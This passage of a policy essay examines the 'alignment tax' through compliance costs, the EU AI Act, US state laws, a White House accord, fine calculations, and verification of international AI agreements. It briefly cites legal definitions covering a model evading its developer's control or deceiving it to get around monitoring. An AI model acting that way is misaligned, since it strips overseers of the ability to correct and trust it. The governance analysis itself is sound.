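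Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If paperwork and audits cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of it on them, and one with $100 million spends 10 percent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued in December that inconsistent state rules could be especially expensive for small businesses. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors.

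Secrecy can have the same effect as cost, because a company can't prepare for a rule that only its larger rivals have seen. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had discussed a federal framework for frontier models with leading AI companies but had not published it, which annoyed smaller companies.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as New York does with its $500 million revenue limit. New York also charges covered companies proportional shares of the cost of running the scheme. For a company at the limit, the hypothetical $10 million bill would be 2 percent of revenue. But the exemption leaves a gap in coverage, since a small company with a very capable model could be as dangerous as a large one. A limit based only on capability would close the gap but bring back the cost problem, unless the government paid for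 small companies' compliance. Having fewer companies at the frontier isn't purely bad for safety, since more competitors meant more risk in most of the race models.

Rules can also go out of date. If a 2019 law had specified how developers must align AI, it might have described systems that hardly anyone builds now. At the same event as Schruers, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a federal proposal to block state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. He was defending the states' power to respond to new risks, but the speed of change is an equally strong argument against any statute that specifies a technique.

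A law can avoid this by requiring a result and leaving the method open, or by having developers write their own rules and revise them regularly. The first approach requires a test of whether the developer achieved the result, which brings back the verification problem. The second, which most existing US law takes, keeps the rules current, but a developer is unlikely to write a rule that burdens it much.

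### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making developers pay for alignment. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU have had to maintain technical documentation and a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. These requirements don't make a model safer, but Article 55 also requires companies to evaluate models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk and to reduce those risks, among other duties. Meeting these duties could cost a company substantial money and possibly delay a release.

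The EU has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict its access to the market, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks after enforcement began, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information and asked the providers of the riskiest models extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The office has also set up a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

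How much the Act makes developers spend on alignment will depend on what the AI Office accepts as enough. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team to judge whether several of the world's largest companies have done enough about risks that even the companies don't fully understand.

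### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois all require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

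New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike many AI laws, it deals directly with alignment. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in a way that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

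The Act requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer sets danger thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one, but leaves the developer to decide where the thresholds should be and how much protection is enough. The developer has a legal duty to keep the promises in its framework, such as a promise to pause training at some level of danger, so promising much less leaves it with fewer duties. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause, in February 2026, would have been legal under such a rule. The Act may even discourage strong promises, since breaking one can now lead to a fine.

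New York will have some capacity to check. A new state office will run the scheme, and a research centre at Binghamton University, launched with $55 million in donations and capital, will help it review the frameworks and evaluate advanced systems independently. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Developers must register to operate a frontier model legally in the state, but registration requires only names, addresses, owners and a fee. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fee, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

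Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the only one of the three laws that requires annual independent audits, and it sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

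Auditing is an improvement because it makes a false claim harder to sustain. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements. But a company can comply fully with a weak framework. The audit could confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, even if the model that passed them was still misaligned.

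All three state laws therefore require developers to spend money mainly on disclosure, and Illinois also requires them to pay for an audit. The laws could still indirectly increase spending on alignment. Customers, investors and rival companies can read the frameworks, and a developer that has to report an incident within days has a stronger reason to prevent one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers of control, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models' alignment during training and use, so that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, outside auditors check it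 again, and an independent board committee reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's terms are closer to alignment than anything in the state laws, since the companies agreed to monitor their models' behaviour as well as describe their procedures. But the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no enforcement mechanism, so *F* in the two-company example is zero. Avani Desai criticises the accord's independent assessments and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI audits, which gives her a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, but the question is fair because the scheme has no regulator.

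The accord may gain some legal force anyway. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that didn't sign. A court deciding whether a developer had been careless might then ask why it lacked controls that its competitors had publicly adopted. The FTC, which is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, might also scrutinize a company that advertised controls it didn't have.

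### How far the fines go

We can use the two-company example to get a rough sense of these penalties. Suppose the customers who leave are always worth twice the cost of the method, as they were there. A company will then use any method that costs up to

$$W = \frac{h + pF}{3}$$

With no law, this is $333 million a year. The table shows how much each maximum fine would add to *W* if it applied to a company that skipped the method. The EU figure assumes the company has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion.

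| Law | Maximum fine | Added to *W* if detection is certain | Added to *W* if detection is 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $500 million | $125 million |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Illinois | $3 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| White House accord | none | 0 | 0 |

The state fines are too small to change a company's decision about an expensive method, even if every offender pays. The deterrent is larger than the fines in the table, because a regulator could count several violations and the company would also suffer bad publicity. But at $3 million each, it would take hundreds of violations to reach the $2 billion that a company gained by skipping the method in the original example. The EU's fine could be large enough to change the decision, and losing access to the European market would cost many companies more than the fine.

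Small fines may be enough for laws that require so little. Good estimates of what these laws cost each developer are scarce, but the extra cost for the leading companies is probably low. New York's legislature notes in the Act that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The best-known number in the American debate is CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and does not measure what a developer spends on compliance.

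Stronger laws are possible. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override state laws only where they are weaker, and to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trump prefers "self-policing", so it's hard to predict what could become law before 2029. Most of the additions are again disclosure and audits, and the power to suspend a model would cost a developer far more than either.

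### Why regulation still depends on the tax

Regulation can partly substitute for a low tax, but this becomes much harder as the tax rises. The next table shows the two companies again, assuming a detection rate of one in four and, as before, lost customers worth twice the cost of the method.

| Yearly cost of the method | Gain from skipping it | Fine needed | What each company gets if both comply |
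|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 billion | none | none | $4.75 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | over $2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | over $8 billion | $4 billion |
| $2 billion | $5 billion | over $20 billion | $3 billion |

If the method's cost doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, the necessary fine becomes two and a half times as large, equal to four years of a company's original earnings. The companies also lose their own reason to support the law. Each gets $3 billion if both skip the method, so at a cost of $2 billion they are no better off under the law, and at a higher cost they would be better off without it.

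Companies sometimes fight laws they dislike and win. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Colorado's law wasn't about loss of control, and the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change. Still, the case shows that a requirement can disappear quickly when powerful opponents think it costs too much.

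A high tax also makes every gap in the law more valuable. If compliance reduces a company's output by 1 percent, a rival that is exempt or based in another country gains little, but if compliance halves the company's output, that rival could soon dominate the market.

Regulation can also lower the tax. Without a rule, a developer that finds a way to reduce the tax benefits only if it already wanted to align its models. When every developer has to meet the same standard, the one with the lowest tax has an advantage, so companies have a commercial reason to research ways to reduce it. This works only if the rule requires a result, because a rule that requires a particular method leaves developers nothing to improve except the tax that method imposes.

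Regulation therefore seems a realistic substitute for a low tax when the tax is moderate, say a few months' delay or 10% more computation, and an inspector can check compliance. For a higher tax, a government would need penalties far harsher than any in current law and enough public support to keep them for years. A low-tax method with no reliable test would also be hard to require, so researchers who want their method to become law need to develop a way to check it as well as lower its tax.

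## Agreements between rival states

A government can make every developer in its territory bear the same alignment tax, but developers elsewhere can avoid it. Christiano objects to relying on regulation because a less careful country may then overtake the one that handicapped its own AI industry. Preventing this would require an agreement between countries.

### How a national rule can fail abroad

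A company that dislikes a rule might train its models in another country and still sell access to them at home. The EU deals with this by requiring foreign companies to comply with its rules before they sell there. That protects European customers, but it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally in a country with no such rule.

Foreign rivals might also catch up. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, partly because Chinese companies are short of computation. Suppose that a country has a lead of *L* months, and a new law slows its progress to a fraction *f* of its rival's pace. The rival draws level after

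$$\frac{L}{1-f}$$

months. With a six-month lead, a law that slows progress by 10 percent uses up the lead in five years. A law that halves the pace uses it up in one year, and a complete halt in six months. The overtaking objection is therefore strong against a method with a high alignment tax and fairly weak against one with a low tax. (The formula assumes that the rival keeps its pace, which a rival that depends on copying the leader couldn't do.)

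Finally, if a foreign developer releases an open model without the required alignment method, no government can recall the copies. The best open models are only a few months behind the closed ones. Chinese President Xi Jinping has also urged other countries to take advantage of open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

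### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement could stop all of this if each government could tell whether the others were complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The country produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it says it did.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the agreement requires.
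- The country's known data centres did nothing except the declared work.
- The country has no hidden data centres, and no large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks, so doing three of them well isn't enough.

The accounting also has to be very accurate. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 98 percent of their running time over a year. The other 2 percent is equivalent to 20,000 chips running all year. Baker and colleagues count a few thousand chips running for several months as large-scale use, so a serious violation could fit within the margin of error.

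Hidden chips are even harder to monitor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A state could probably conceal a site of that size. If developers learn to spread one training run over many locations, twenty such sites could together train a model on 100,000 chips. Even if this made the run 30 percent more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips from the factory onwards, which is more practical because fewer than 20 plants make them.

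### How soon verification could be ready

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody could reliably verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that governments could do so after five years of serious effort. Some of the tools would be ready earlier:

| Tool | Estimated readiness | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips, with cameras to watch them | technically possible now | Scher and Thiergart |
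| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | little preparation needed, but effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices placed outside the AI chip | perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor and tamper-proof case added to existing chips | one to two years to develop, about a year to produce and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with better built-in security | at least two years, then over a year to replace most older chips | Scher and Thiergart |

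The estimate of several months is probably optimistic for a device that has to withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both built-in and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Each estimate also counts from when somebody commits the money and staff, so a five-year estimate from 2025 doesn't mean verification will be ready in 2030.

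*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect AI training with a power meter that the data centre's operator doesn't control. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the power they draw rises and falls about once a second. In tests using only simulated data, the meter detected most disguised training runs within a day. The only disguise that often worked for short periods needed about two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model. Other kinds of work with a similar rhythm could set off a false alarm.

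Other work looks at how to check what a data centre did. If an inspector reruns a sample of a model's declared work, small rounding differences can make honest results look suspicious or give a cheat an excuse for results that don't match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the results can match exactly if the inspector knows certain details of the hardware and software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world, as raw evidence for later checks.

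An agreement might not need perfect detection if hiding a training run takes enough extra computation. A government that has to double its computation to hide a run gains nothing by cheating to avoid an alignment method that adds 10 percent. It might still gain if the method made training take five times as much computation, or if the agreement banned the run altogether. A lower alignment tax therefore makes it easier to deter cheating with imperfect inspection.

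### Slowing down compared with using a costly method

An agreement to slow down AI development mostly regulates hardware. Inspectors can count chips, measure power and look for training runs above an agreed size without learning much about how a model works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in training, restrict dangerous research, and track AI chips to check that members comply.

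An agreement to use a particular alignment method concerns what the chips calculate. Two training runs could use the same number of chips for the same number of days and draw the same power, although only one included the method. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to the training data and code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets and may matter to national security. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, built and guarded jointly by both sides, where a computer could check the secret material and reveal only whether the training complied. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order".

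Alignment can also take very little computation, as it did for InstructGPT. Baker and colleagues warn that their methods might confirm that 90 percent of a model's training data follows a rule but miss a violation in the rest, because breaking the rule would take little computation. A state could also use the required method while inspectors watched, then undo its effects later with brief extra training on a few chips.

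Scher and Thiergart consider a broader rule under which each developer would have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An international body would approve it, and inspectors would check that the developer followed it. Scher and Thiergart think this could work with the right technology, but for now it would probably require foreign inspectors to read the developer's code. The safety case would also have to be correct.

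Rival states have less reason to cheat on an agreement to use alignment methods with a low tax, because a country gains little by secretly skipping one and takes on extra risk itself. They would be more tempted to cheat on a long pause in AI development, but inspectors would have a much better chance of noticing. The worst case is a method with a high tax that leaves no outward sign, such as a training technique that halves a model's usefulness. Every government would have a strong reason to skip it and would suspect the others of doing so.

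### Montreal and Kyoto

Two environmental treaties suggest how strongly cost affects cooperation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared them in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), using projections of each treaty's costs and benefits to the United States.

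| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| First target | cut CFC use by half in about a decade | cut industrialised countries' emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels, on average, in 2008–2012 |
| Projected cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Projected benefit to the United States | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Participation | every UN member | the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia took no targets after 2012 |

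Companies could replace CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans at a moderate price, partly because the Montreal Protocol created a market for substitutes. Replacing coal and oil in the 1990s would have affected almost the whole economy. When Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, its environment minister said staying would have meant sending about C$14 billion abroad to make up for missed targets.

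A version of the overtaking objection also came up in the debate over the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the treaty, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. The final treaty set no binding limits for China or India, so American companies would have faced costs that many of their competitors avoided.

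Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even without a treaty. In the same projections, the benefit of acting alone was about $1.4 trillion, more than 60 times the cost. The United States therefore had no reason to wait for other countries, and it could press them to join. An alignment method with a similarly low cost and large benefit to its user might spread in the same way, with each government requiring it for its own country's safety.

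The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cost, however, because the projected benefits differed even more than the costs did. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change. Governments might join a very costly AI agreement if they believed it would prevent a catastrophe, and might reject even a cheap one if they didn't.

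AI also differs from CFCs in ways that make cooperation harder:

- **Military and economic power.** A country that gave up CFCs didn't become weaker than its rivals. A country that gives up the most capable AI might.
- **Detection.** In 2018, scientists reported from air samples that somebody was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Nobody can detect a secret training run by sampling the air.
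- **Tolerance for cheating.** The ozone layer can survive some illegal production, and emissions of that chemical soon fell again. A single unaligned superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.
- **Known substitutes.** Chemists could test whether a new coolant damaged ozone, but researchers can't yet test an alignment method on a system more capable than its overseers. Even the CFC substitutes had a serious flaw, because many are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to phase these down in 2016, but they might get no second chance with a flawed alignment method.

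An agreement on AI could work with fewer countries than a climate treaty, which needs dozens of large emitters. Nearly all the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the danger for a while.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their Washington summit in late September, they agreed to hold the next round by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The United States calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the ministry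 didn't adopt the term.

The White House announcement left open when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it and what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said possible topics included uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). In November, he said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

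Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media. But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow it.

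None of these agreements limits training or requires an alignment method. A warning system could still be useful, because both governments would learn more about how AI systems get out of control. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set one up, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other.

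Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that the current relationship can support. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, so neither sees much reason to accept limits. At the World Economic Forum, in remarks quoted by tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Amodei wished for five to ten years to develop the technology, but thought an enforceable agreement in which both countries slowed down would be "very hard". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models, so it's unclear who would negotiate the details or carry them out.

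AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* instead proposes sending human auditors into each leading company, which would avoid the wait for new hardware. Most AI companies already log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes, so auditors using these records might notice forbidden research as well as forbidden training runs. They could also check whether a company was using a required alignment method.

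The political obstacle is considerable, though. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly withheld some information even from evaluators they had invited, and each government would be asking its companies to open their records to a rival state. McGuire and the AI Frontiers article don't necessarily contradict each other, since McGuire doubts that the governments are willing, while the article argues that they would be able.

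Governments' willingness to cooperate can change quickly. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 11 September attacks led to fairly rapid cooperation, even between rivals. If a serious AI accident had the same effect, governments could send inspectors almost at once, but they might wait years for the other tools. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China now, before either country has decided to slow down.
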